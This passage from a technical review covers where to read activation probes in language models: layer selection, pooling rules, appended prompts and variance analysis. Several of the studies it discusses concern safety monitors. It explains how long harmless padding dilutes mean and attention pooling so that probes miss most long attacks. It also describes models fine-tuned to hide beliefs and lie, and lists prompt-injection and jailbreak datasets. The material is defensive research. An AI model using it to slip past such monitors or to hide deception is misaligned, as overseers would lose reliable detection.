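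Fujikawa and Sato (2026) found much more consistent peaks in their layer sweep in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*. They used Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers), Mistral Nemo 12B (40 layers) and Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers). The models gave one-sentence answers to questions from four datasets, and another language model labelled the answers. Fujikawa and Sato compared seven detectors, some reading one token and others pooling over the answer. They trained each detector at every second layer and chose the layer by AUROC on validation data.

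The median chosen layer was 14 of 32, 18 of 40 and 36 of 80 in the three models, or 44–45% of depth. Fujikawa and Sato describe the test curves as peaking at roughly 40–45% of depth, although the ranges they list, such as layers 12–16 of 32, run from 38% to 50%. The curves are flat near their peaks. For the pooling detectors, moving one step (two layers) from the chosen layer lowered AUROC by a median of 0.5 points, and by less than 1.3 points in nine cases out of ten. One step is about 6% of the depth of the smallest model but 2.5% of the largest, so these figures combine moves of different relative size. Fujikawa and Sato give no equivalent figures for detectors that read a single token.

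They repeated the selection on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, with responses of up to 256 tokens. The chosen layers were much more scattered.

| Model | Layers in model | Chosen on short answers | Chosen on long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 14–30 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 40 | 16–20 | 6–18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 30–76 | 0–76 |

The wide range for the 70B model on short answers comes from a few exceptions, since 23 of the 28 chosen layers lie between layers 30 and 46. Fujikawa and Sato note that the exceptions occur where the validation curve is flattest, so small differences determine which layer is chosen.

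Chance probably explains part of the scatter on long answers as well. The layer selected for one detector on the 70B model was layer 0, apparently the embedding, but the detector's test AUROC was only 0.528, so the selection means almost nothing. The max-pooling detector had the highest test AUROC on long answers in all three models, yet its selected layers were at 44%, 20% and 95% of depth. For the 70B model, the validation data contained only 105 hallucinated responses among 948. An AUROC of 0.78 on that many examples has a standard error of almost 0.03, and probably more here, because the model gave five responses to each prompt. Validation data of this size can't reliably separate layers whose true AUROCs differ by 0.01.

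Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found that the best layer depends on the dataset. They tested three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 28, 36 and 64 layers, on TriviaQA (short factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics with written-out reasoning) and MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions). They read the activations either just before the model began its answer or, once the answer was complete, at the second-last token. They chose the layer for the linear probes using 1,000 validation examples. The table gives the median relative depth of the best layer across the three models.

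| Dataset | Before the answer | Second-last token |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 58% | 68% |
| GSM8K | 69% | 69% |
| MedQA | 83% | 89% |

A median of three values is fragile, and one of the three MedQA values is close to arbitrary because the linear probe on the smallest model barely beat chance, with an AUROC of 0.514. This can't explain the whole shift, however. For the median to be 83% of depth, at least one of the two larger models must have had its MedQA peak at that depth or later.

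Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting layers from the end of the model as a more stable way to locate the best layer. This count is fairly stable across model sizes. For probes applied before the answer, the median best layer is 9, 11 and 11 layers from the end in the three models, while its relative depth rises from 68% to 83%. The count varies more across datasets. From TriviaQA to MedQA, the median falls from 15 layers to 9 before the answer, and from 15 to 3 at the second-last token.

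### How a flat peak can move

The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Fujikawa and Sato measured how much probe performance drops at layers near the chosen one, on data like those used to choose it. Mrykhin and Malykh compared which layer performed best across different kinds of questions. Performance can be nearly the same at layers around the peak on every dataset, even if the peak is at a different layer for each.

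The studies also differ in how similar their datasets are. All four short-answer datasets in the first study ask for a one-sentence factual answer, so it isn't surprising that probes peak at the same layer on all of them. Mathematics problems and medical multiple-choice questions differ more from each other. A model may have to do more computation before a probe can predict from its activations whether it will get a medical question right. That would move the peak to a later layer, but neither study tests this.

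The peaks differ even on TriviaQA, which both studies used. The layers selected for Fujikawa and Sato's last-token probe were at 40–45% of depth, while the median for the second-last token in Qwen3 was 68%. The studies used different models, prompts and exact tokens, so the cause of the difference is unclear. A rule such as "read at 45% of depth" therefore needs checking before it is used on another model family.

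A flat peak shows that a small error in the layer barely lowers the probe's score on that kind of data, but not that the same layer will work on new data. In a 36-layer model, 58% and 83% of depth are layers 21 and 30, nine layers apart. Suppose the score drops 0.5 points two layers from the peak. If the loss grows in proportion to distance, it is about 2 points at nine layers. If it grows with the square of the distance, as it does near the top of a smooth peak, it is about 10 points. Measuring the score only at the peak and two layers away can't distinguish these cases.

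The most direct test would be to choose a layer on one dataset, train and test a probe at that layer on another, and measure how much performance is lost. Mrykhin and Malykh report which layers were best but not this loss. They did test whether the probes themselves transfer. On Gemma 3 12B, linear probes trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third had an AUROC of only 0.51–0.57. That is a far larger problem than a small error in layer, but it doesn't show that the layer was wrong. The layer may have contained a usable signal on the new dataset, in a direction the probes didn't learn from the other two.

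### Choosing a layer without labels

A full sweep requires a probe for every layer and labelled data to compare them. Several researchers have tried to choose the layer from the activations alone, which takes little computation. In the study by Batra and colleagues, training probes took about 50 of the 66.5 GPU-hours, while computing the geometric measures took about 2. A rule that never uses the labels also avoids selection bias if the researcher fixed the rule in advance.

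The proposed measures use either a matrix in which each row is one text's activation at a given layer, or the sequence of token vectors within each text.

- Effective rank, also called RankMe, measures how many directions the activations make substantial use of. If σ(i) are the singular values of the matrix (the amount of spread along each of its main directions) and p(i) = σ(i)/Σσ, the effective rank is exp(−Σ p(i) log p(i)). Four equal singular values give 4. Values in the proportions 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. The rule picks the layer with the highest value.
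- Intrinsic dimension estimates how many coordinates one would need to describe the cloud of activations locally. The TwoNN method takes each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours and computes their ratio μ. In d dimensions, log μ averages 1/d, so if the second neighbour is typically about 10% further away than the first, the estimate is about 10. The simplest rule again picks the highest value.
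- Curvature treats the token vectors of one text as points along a path and averages the angle by which the path turns at each point. A straight path scores zero. The rule picks the layer with the lowest curvature.

Wang and colleagues tested these three rules on hallucination detection, along with three criteria that do need labels: the probe's validation loss, the size of its gradient relative to its weights, and how consistent the gradient is. None of the six reliably found good layers across models and datasets.

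They then proposed a rule called the First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID). Intrinsic dimension often peaks once in the intermediate layers and again, usually higher, near the output. They hypothesize that the earlier peak reflects abstract meaning, while the later one reflects the wording needed to predict the next token. A rule that takes the highest value would often select the later peak.

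FEPoID checks the local peaks from the shallowest to the deepest. It discards a peak at layer ℓ if the curve rises at every step from layer ℓ+1 to layer ℓ+w and ends above the peak, where w is a window set by the researcher. It selects the first peak that remains, or the shallowest one if none does. Suppose that the intrinsic dimensions of ten layers are 8, 10, 9, 11, 13, 15, 14, 12, 13 and 18, and w = 3. Layer 2 is a local peak, but the next three values rise from 9 to 13, so the rule discards it. The next peak is layer 6, which FEPoID selects because its value of 15 is above layer 9's value of 13, even though layer 10 has the highest value. Wang and colleagues report that FEPoID consistently finds the best layer or one close to it. It only selects the layer, so the researcher still needs labels to train the probe there.

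Batra and colleagues combine several measures into one score for each layer, the Stable Geometry Index:

G = R + C + S + P

The rule first rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 across the model's layers. R is high when a power law fits the singular values badly. C is Z(1 + Z), where Z is the rescaled logarithm of effective rank. S is high when the intrinsic dimension is high and the condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest) is low. P depends only on relative depth, d, and not on the activations. It is d⁴(1 − d), rescaled, and it peaks at d = 0.8 because earlier studies tended to find good layers near there. The rule chooses the layer with the highest G.

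On the 383 encoder sweeps, the results were as follows.

| Rule | Points above last layer | Points below best layer | Picks the best layer | Picks one of the best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Geometry Index | 1.20 | 1.80 | 28.5% | 51.7% |
| Effective rank | 0.45 | 2.55 | 23.8% | 42.8% |
| Last layer | 0 | 3.00 | 23.5% | 38.9% |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.90 | 3.89 | 15.4% | 34.7% |

For comparison, a random choice in a 12-layer model would pick the best layer 8% of the time and one of the best three 25% of the time. The index recovers 40% of the gap between the last layer and the best, a gain of 1.20 points (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.54). The poor result for intrinsic dimension fits Wang and colleagues' finding that its highest value is an unreliable guide, although they studied very different models and tasks.

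There are reasons to discount the index's advantage. Without the depth term P, its gain falls from 1.20 to 0.73 points, so a good part of the gain comes from prior knowledge about depth rather than from the activations. The main comparison also omits the obvious alternative of always reading at 80% of depth, which needs no labels either. Batra and colleagues compared ten variants of the formula on the same 383 sweeps used for the headline result. If those comparisons influenced the final formula, its reported gain is itself affected by selection bias.

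They also compared the index with a supervised method that learns a weighted mixture of all layers. On the 191 sweeps that used the CLS token, the mixture averaged 0.683, the last layer 0.692, the index 0.697 and the best layer 0.715. The mixture is a weak baseline, since it did worse than the last layer alone. A researcher with labels would more naturally choose the layer with the best validation score.

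The index helped much less on the 48 decoder sweeps, where it was only slightly better than reading the last layer, gaining 0.11 of the available 1.6 points. On Qwen3.5-4B it gained 0.89 of 3.8 points, but over just six sweeps. Rules of this kind would be most useful where there are too few labelled examples to compare layers, as with the 105 hallucinated responses in the long-answer validation data.

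## Experiments that vary the token position or the pooling

In 2024, Orgad and colleagues reported that probes detect errors in a model's answers better at the exact answer tokens, such as a name inside a full sentence, than at the last token. To use those tokens, a program or a second language model must first find the answer in the reply, and many replies contain no short answer. Researchers have since tested methods that work on any text, such as averaging the activations across all tokens, letting the probe learn which tokens matter, or adding a fixed piece of text at the end and applying the probe there.

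### Nineteen pooling rules on one corpus

The broadest comparison of pooling rules is *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026), a single-author preprint. Agarwal compared 19 rules on 17 properties of text, including academic tone, toxicity, hedging and the use of causal connectives. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, all without chat training. The corpus has 37,693 passages, most 300–500 tokens long. For each property, Agarwal computed AUROC by five-fold cross-validation on about 700 positive and 700 negative training passages.

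Agarwal kept the layer fixed within each model, using whichever of three candidates gave mean pooling the highest average AUROC (layers 31, 28 and 16 respectively). The table gives each rule's AUROC averaged over properties and models, and its average rank among the 19 rules, where 1 is best.

| Pooling rule | AUROC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of four segment means | 0.7799 | 4.70 |
| Mean over the ten attention heads that probe best | 0.7727 | 6.76 |
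| Mean weighted by the attention each token receives | 0.7702 | 7.82 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.7700 | 6.97 |
| Mean of grammatically linked tokens (failed to run as intended) | 0.7700 | 7.30 |
| Mean after rescaling each vector to length 1 | 0.7692 | 7.97 |
| Mean of the last token of each word | 0.7688 | 7.06 |
| Mean of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 0.7684 | 6.85 |
| Mean of subjects, verbs and objects | 0.7677 | 7.33 |
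| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.7659 | 12.30 |
| One random token | 0.7649 | 7.88 |
| Last token | 0.7640 | 13.12 |
| Mean of the last 8 tokens | 0.7605 | 13.67 |
| Mean of the last 4 tokens | 0.7597 | 13.42 |
| Maximum of each coordinate | 0.7475 | 11.64 |
| Mean of named entities | 0.7377 | 12.42 |
| "CLS" token | 0.6633 | 13.33 |
| Mean weighted towards rare words | 0.6057 | 16.45 |
| First token | 0.5018 | 13.00 |

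The best rule beats the last token by only 0.016, and 14 of the 19 rules score between 0.7597 and 0.7799. A single random token does as well as the last one, which is plausible for a property like academic tone that shows throughout a passage. The first token scores at chance because it is the same marker for every passage and comes before all the text.

Four of the rules raise doubts about the code. The rule based on grammatical links found none in any passage, so it always fell back to the plain mean, as Agarwal acknowledges. The first-token rule and the "CLS" rule are both defined as the vector of the first token, yet they score 0.50 and 0.66.

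The winning rule also looks suspect. It splits a passage into four equal segments, averages each, and averages the four results. This equals the plain mean of all tokens when the number of tokens is divisible by four. With 401 tokens, the last segment has 98 tokens and the others 101, so tokens in the last segment count about 2% more than under the plain mean. Such a small change should hardly affect the score, but the rule beats the plain mean by 0.010, well over half of its lead over the last token. The two rules differ more on some much shorter passages for toxicity and deference, but those two properties would each have to gain 0.08 to account for the whole difference. The code may therefore not match the formula.

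The average also hides large differences between properties. On six easy properties, nearly every rule scores above 0.90. On six of medium difficulty, including toxicity, sentiment and frustration, Agarwal reports that the winning rule beats the last token by 0.042–0.113 for each property and model. For Llama, however, the winning rule's average lead across all properties is just 0.0034. If it leads by at least 0.042 on six of them, the last token must lead by about 0.018 on average on the other eleven. A researcher therefore can't infer the better rule for a new property from the overall average.

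Agarwal describes the scores on the remaining five properties as near chance, but the four averages given in the text are 0.39–0.41. With 1,400 passages, the standard error of an AUROC at chance is about 0.015, so these probes tend to rank negative passages above positive ones. This may be due to how the passages were made. For these properties, each negative passage is a positive one with the telltale words removed or replaced. If cross-validation puts one version in the training data and the other in the test data, the probe can learn to associate their shared topic with the training version's label, which is wrong for the test version.

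Scores below 0.5 also distort the ranks. The first-token rule carries no information, yet its average rank is slightly better than the last token's. It would rank first wherever every other rule scores below 0.5. If it ranked first on five properties and 18th on the other twelve, its average would be 13.0, which matches the table. Agarwal's finding that the winner is significantly better than the last token comes from a test on such ranks. The test also leaves out four of the six middling properties, because a small neural network predicted them noticeably better than a linear probe did.

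According to the paper, the method of building the direction matters more than pooling. The difference of means averages 0.7373 over all pooling rules, against 0.5908 for RepE, a method that builds a direction from differences between pairs of examples. This gap of about 0.15 is nine times the gap between the best pooling rule and the last token, but it is between the best and worst of four methods, and the gap between the best and worst pooling rules is larger, at 0.28. The difference of means and logistic regression, the two methods most probe studies choose from, differ by only 0.006.

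### Three readings of the same texts

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared fewer rules but measured the differences more carefully. They read chat-trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models at a layer chosen in advance, about 44% of the way through each model. The two tasks were to tell true from false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and to tell positive from negative reviews.

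Their probe direction is a difference of means, partly corrected for the spread within each class. They compared three readings.

- Last token. They fit the direction to last-token activations and score the last token.
- Mean. They average each text's activations, fit a new direction to the averages, and score the average.
- Maximum. They keep the last-token direction, score every token with it, and take the highest score.

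For each reading, they chose the strength of the correction on one held-out set and measured AUROC on another. They then resampled the questions or reviews 1,000 times and computed the difference in AUROC between two readings each time. Because both readings use the same items, chance variation that affects both cancels out, so the intervals are narrower than one would expect from the separate intervals for each score. The table gives the differences from the last token, with 95% intervals.

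| Task | Model | Last token | Mean minus last | Maximum minus last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.016 (−0.026 to −0.007) | −0.051 (−0.066 to −0.036) |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.007 (−0.015 to +0.001) | −0.092 (−0.114 to −0.073) |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.013 (−0.023 to −0.005) | −0.101 (−0.126 to −0.078) |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | +0.006 (−0.001 to +0.015) | −0.043 (−0.063 to −0.025) |
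| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | +0.015 (+0.003 to +0.029) | −0.078 (−0.106 to −0.050) |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | +0.009 (+0.001 to +0.019) | −0.054 (−0.076 to −0.034) |

Mean pooling is slightly better for sentiment, but none of the differences is statistically significant after correcting for the 18 comparisons. For truthfulness it is slightly worse, and the difference is significant in two models. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm for sentiment because sentiment is spread over the whole review. Whether an answer is true may only become clear once the answer is complete.

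Maximum pooling is significantly worse in all six cases, lowering AUROC by 0.04–0.10. These losses are at least as large as the effect of layer choice in the same study, where AUROC varied by at most 0.04 across layers from 38% to 88% of the model's depth.

The direction was never fitted for maximum pooling, so this result doesn't show that maximum pooling is a bad rule. Activations at earlier tokens have different averages and a different spread, so a direction that separates true from false at the last token can respond to something else at those tokens. For example, suppose the last token scores +2 in true answers and −2 in false ones, while personal names score anywhere from 3 to 6 regardless of truth. The last token separates the answers perfectly, but in any answer with a name, the maximum is a name's score. A probe trained on every token, or trained with maximum pooling, would learn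 to give names a low score. Sadeghi and Becker point out that they did not test a direction fitted across all token positions. They did try directions fitted to averaged activations and scored by the maximum. These never beat the last token, but they weren't fitted to individual tokens.

"Maximum pooling" also refers to different calculations. McKenzie and colleagues take the highest token score, as do Sadeghi and Becker. Agarwal takes the highest value of each coordinate separately, and so does *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026). The resulting vector can combine numbers from hundreds of tokens and may not resemble any one token's activation. The poor result for the maximum in Agarwal's table is therefore weak evidence about how well a maximum over token scores works.

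The last token has a clearer advantage when the text ends with the information that defines the task. In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of 35 key–value pairs followed by a request for one of them. They used a linear probe to predict the requested pair's position in the list. In the GPT-Neo and Pythia models, the final token did at least as well as mean pooling. A token inside the list can't carry information about a request that comes after it, so most of the vectors in the mean don't help the probe.

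### Learned weights and very long inputs

Between the mean and the maximum lies softmax pooling, one of the rules McKenzie and colleagues tested. It weights each token by its own score:

pooled score = Σ a(t) s(t), where a(t) = exp(s(t)/φ) / Σ exp(s(u)/φ)

The constant φ, called the temperature, controls how much more weight high scores get than low ones. For token scores of 0, 0, 4 and 0, the result is 1.08 at φ = 40, close to the mean of 1, and 3.79 at φ = 1, close to the maximum of 4.

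Attention pooling learns the weights separately from the scores, so a token can count heavily as evidence that the property is absent, which softmax pooling doesn't allow. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) also describes covariance pooling, which averages products of coordinates across tokens. If two coordinates take the values (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in one text, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in another, the mean is (0, 0) in both, but the product of the coordinates averages +1 in the first and −1 in the second. The drawback is the size of the result, since a vector of 8,192 numbers has about 67 million such products.

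A probe with more flexible pooling can perform worse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that attention pooling was consistently worse than a linear probe with mean pooling at flagging harmful replies from six models. The probes took as input each token's angular distance from 600 reference examples, instead of raw activations, so that a probe trained on one model could run on another. The paper's explanation is that an attention probe also has to learn which tokens to pool, and has few examples to learn this from when one class is rare. Balancing the classes didn't remove the disadvantage, so class imbalance can't be the whole explanation.

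Kramár and colleagues measured the largest effects from the choice of pooling. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, partly because long ones raised the cost of training 22-fold, and then tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens. In the long attacks, a short harmful request came before, after or within a large amount of harmless code. The long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. They set each probe's threshold using validation data that contained no long prompts.

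| Pooling in training | Pooling in testing | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Mean | Maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum | Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Windowed attention probe | Highest average over 10-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
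| Attention, with long prompts in training | Attention | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The first two rows use the same kind of linear probe, trained the same way, so the difference between their results comes almost entirely from pooling at test time. The probes miss 13.7% and 11.4% of short attacks, a gap of about 2 points, but on long attacks the gap is 97 points. This agrees with the earlier calculation that, if only a few tokens show the property, the mean falls further behind the maximum as texts get longer.

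Attention pooling fails for a related reason, because its weights must sum to one over all tokens. Suppose ten harmful tokens each have an attention score 8 higher than the rest, giving each e⁸ ≈ 2,981 times the weight of a harmless token. Together they receive 97% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 3% in a 900,000-token prompt. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raises no false alarms on long inputs and misses most attacks, although they write that it raises too many alarms.

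Taking the maximum prevents dilution, but makes a high score on harmless text more likely as the text gets longer. Suppose token scores are independent and normally distributed, and a threshold causes false alarms on 1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts. A harmless 900,000-token prompt then has on average nine tokens above that threshold, so nearly all such prompts cause false alarms. Real token scores aren't independent, and the measured false-alarm rate for the attention probe with a maximum was 44%. Length isn't the only problem, since the moving-average rule also raised false alarms on harmless multi-turn conversations about security from 8% to 75%.

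Training the probe with max pooling reduced false alarms on long prompts from 44% to 8%, which supports the view that a probe should be trained with the same pooling rule it will be used with. But the improvement was fragile, since a version with 20 attention heads instead of the default number had a false-alarm rate of 82%.

The windowed probe was a better compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so a harmful token shares the attention weight with only nine others, however long the prompt is. On a combined error measure that weights false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily, the windowed probe scored 2.64%, ordinary attention scored 3.53%, and attention trained on long prompts scored 2.38%.

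Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. They highlighted the windowed probe after comparing pooling rules on the test sets, so its reported error may be slightly too low. This selection can't explain a fall from 88% to 3% in missed attacks, but it could affect the ranking of the best probes, which were statistically indistinguishable. Ordinary attention pooling did very well on public datasets where training and test texts came from the same source. The evidence against it applies only to inputs much longer than those in training.

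### Giving every input the same place to read

The last token of a text may be a noun in one input and a question mark in another, so the vectors at that position differ in ways unrelated to the property being probed. Tokens from the chat template avoid this problem because they are the same in every input.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, compared probes at several token positions. They had models choose between pairs of tasks, calculated from these choices how much the model preferred each task, and trained a linear probe to predict that value. They tried the end-of-turn token after the user's message, the token that names the assistant as the next speaker, the newline just before the reply, and an average over the words of the task.

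In Gemma 3 27B, the best correlations between predicted and actual preference at the three template tokens were within 0.01 of each other. Averaging over the task's words gave visibly worse results. In Qwen 3.5 122B, the newline and the speaker token did slightly better than the end-of-turn token, and the researchers didn't test the average. They chose each model's token and layer on held-out data, settling on the end-of-turn token for Gemma and the newline for Qwen.

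They also tested whether Gemma uses the information at the end-of-turn token. They ran the same pair of tasks in the opposite order, copied the activations at that token into the original run, and checked whether the model's choice changed. Copying a single layer's activations had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices from layer 28 to layer 34, and had almost no effect again at layer 35. This suggests that Gemma stores its choice at the end-of-turn token before replying. A probe can still read the preference well beyond layer 35, so a high probe score at a late layer doesn't mean that the model still uses the information there.

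A researcher can also append text to the input. Tillman and Mossing (2025) showed, on one version of GPT-4o, that adding an instruction describing the task improved probes for safety monitoring on unfamiliar data. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) asked which part of the instruction helps. They added a sentence after the user's message and applied a linear probe at that sentence's last token. In deployment, the system would discard the added text and restore the model's stored state so that the sentence wouldn't affect the reply.

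They trained probes to detect malicious requests and tested each on a dataset left out of training. They used nine datasets with malicious examples and one shared pool of harmless ones. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with no added text.

| Added sentence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
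| Read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Make a decision, in ordinary prose | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Classify the grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Classify the length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Asking for a meaningless A-or-B classification worked about as well as naming the actual classes. David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify improves the ranking, whatever the criterion. An exception is "classify the length", which made the ranking worse on Llama. However, naming the actual classes helped catch more attacks at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms.

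Individual results sometimes differed greatly from the averages. On Llama, the instruction to read carefully helped on two datasets but lowered AUROC on a third from 0.83 to 0.63. The gain from a classification request was smaller when the baseline was a neutral sentence rather than no sentence, but it was still positive in 38 of 52 comparisons. An added sentence also helped probes that pool over many tokens, improving AUROC in 110 of 120 cases across the four kinds of pooling, three models and two layers per model.

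An added instruction changes where the probe reads, but it may also lead the model to compute a classification that it would not otherwise have made, because the model processes the instruction together with the request. In the terms of the earlier theory, the suffix can make information linearly readable as well as gather it in one place. The unrelated sentence comes closest to testing position alone, and it clearly helped only on Gemma.

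In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute applied a similar idea to lying. They trained a probe on conversations that include a follow-up question about the model's honesty. Researchers had applied probes to such questions before, but this method also includes the question in the training data.

Cooney and colleagues first tested lies that models told because their prompts instructed or pressured them to. They included 31 models and also tested an earlier activation probe and a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions. Detection was generally better on more capable models. Half the prompts that induced lying also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged, which made the follow-up question a harder test.

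They then fine-tuned 13 models to hide a behaviour or belief. One model, for example, assumed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. The models' written reasoning showed that they held the belief they denied. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so chance is 0.5. The median was 0.65 for the follow-up probe, and 0.52 and 0.50 for the two earlier detectors. On prompted lies in the same base models, the three detectors' medians had been 0.81–0.85.

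The follow-up probe kept some signal where the others lost nearly all of it, but 0.65 is too low to support a confident claim about what a model believes. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of where the probe reads, because the detectors differ in their training data. Measuring that effect would require two probes trained on the same conversations, one reading the original reply and the other reading the follow-up exchange.

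## Experiments that vary several choices at once

Most of the experiments so far changed one choice and kept the others fixed. Experiments must change several choices together to show whether the layer matters more than, say, the training data, or whether the best layer is the same for every token.

### Dividing the variation between choices

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) divides the variation in a set of scores among the choices that produced them. Suppose a researcher trains four probes, one for each combination of two training prompts and two layers, and gets these AUROCs.

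| | Layer 20 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Prompt B | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The overall average is 0.72. Probes trained with prompt A average 0.10 below it, and those trained with prompt B average 0.10 above it. The average for each layer differs from the overall average by only 0.02. ANOVA squares these differences and averages them over the four probes, which gives 0.01 for the prompt and 0.0004 for the layer. The total variance is 0.0104, so the prompt explains 96% of it and the layer 4%.

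Explained variance is based on squared effects, which makes small effects look even smaller. In this example, the prompt effect is five times as large as the layer effect but explains 25 times as much variance.

The example is also unusually simple, because moving to layer 25 adds 0.04 with either prompt. If the move helped with one prompt and hurt with the other, the two choices would interact. An analysis that doesn't list interactions separately combines them with noise in the residual, which is the variance that no single choice explains.

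### 2,000 deception probes

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used ANOVA on 2,000 deception probes. They built on a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In that design, a system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive, and the model's reply is the same factual statement in both cases. The probe learns to identify which prompt the model received from the reply's activations.

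The experiment varied the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the token rule. The token rules were the first 5 tokens of the reply, the first 10, all but the last 5, all but the last 10, and the chat-template tokens alone. The experiment was run on Gemma 2 9B and repeated on Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the percentage of variance in AUROC that each choice explains, and the residual.

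| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token rule | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Residual | 23.6% | 18.4% |

Natarajan and colleagues concluded that the prompt matters much more than the layer or token rule, so they held those two constant for the rest of the study. Their result is good evidence that the wording of the training prompt matters a great deal for this kind of probe, but much weaker evidence that the layer and token position hardly matter.

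After taking square roots to undo the squaring, the typical layer effect is about a fifth of the typical prompt effect on Gemma and more than a quarter on Llama. The size of the layer effect in AUROC depends on how widely the 2,000 scores were spread. If their standard deviation were 0.15, a 2.7% share would correspond to a gap of about 0.06 between the best and worst of three evenly spaced layers. For comparison, the best single prompt pair raised average AUROC across ten test datasets by 0.032, from 0.689 to 0.721.

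The prompt also differs from the other choices because it changes what the probe learns to detect, whereas the layer, for example, changes only where in the model the probe is applied. Some prompt pairs contrast honesty with white lies, others with forgery or concealment. The study's 57 pairs include seven controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking. If the sweep included these controls, they probably increased the prompt's share of the variance. For a researcher who has already chosen a prompt, the relevant figure is the layer's share of the remaining variance, which is 9% on Gemma and 20% on Llama.

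A share of variance also depends on the range of settings in the sweep. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example adds a very early layer where both prompts give an AUROC of 0.50. The share of variance due to layer rises from 4% to 62%, although the results at the other two layers are unchanged. On Gemma, the sweep covered only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, or 48–74% of the model's depth. A small layer effect is unsurprising in that range, since the layer curves in earlier studies were often flat near their peaks. Natarajan and colleagues don't list the layers they used for Llama, so the larger share for layer on that model could reflect a wider range.

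The token rules were also similar. The training replies are short facts, and in a 12-token fact, "the first 10" and "all but the last 5" share seven tokens. No rule selected only the last token of the reply. The probes appear to have always averaged over the selected tokens, so the 0.6% reflects the choice of tokens but not the choice between mean, maximum and attention pooling.

On Gemma, the residual variance is more than eight times the layer's share. Some of it must be noise. According to the text, the probes' scores came from 150 validation examples, although a figure caption refers to the evaluation datasets. For a probe at chance, the AUROC on 75 positive and 75 negative examples has a standard error of about 0.05, although errors shared by all probes would not add to the variance among their scores. The residual would also contain any interaction between layer and token rule. The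 only interactions Natarajan and colleagues mention are minor ones between the prompt and the training facts.

### Effects that cancel in the average

Interactions with the test data are especially easy to miss, because averaging over datasets before the analysis can remove them. If changing the token position raises accuracy by 20 points on one dataset and lowers it by 20 points on another, the average stays the same and an ANOVA on the averages shows no effect.

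In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on Llama 3.1 8B to recognise malicious prompts. These were harmful requests, attempts to bypass safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that the model reads. The 17 datasets contained about 105,000 prompts in total. For each dataset, Fomin trained a probe on the other 16 and tested it on that dataset.

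Fomin repeated this at seven combinations of layer and token, using two tokens from the chat template. The fifth-last token is the marker that closes the user's message, and the last is a blank line just before the model's reply. The table shows accuracy at five of the seven combinations, for five of the datasets and averaged over all 17.

| Dataset | Layer 31, fifth-last | Layer 31, last | Layer 27, fifth-last | Layer 27, last | Layer 19, fifth-last |
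|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail (instructions hidden in emails) | 71.4% | 29.1% | 84.0% | 24.1% | 58.4% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 42.8% | 65.0% | 44.8% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| InjecAgent (instructions hidden in tool results) | 98.9% | 94.9% | 99.9% | 72.1% | 88.9% |
| BIPIA (instructions hidden in emails, code and tables) | 63.1% | 63.3% | 59.9% | 49.8% | 7.4% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 79.4% | 82.2% | 73.4% | 86.3% | 63.4% |
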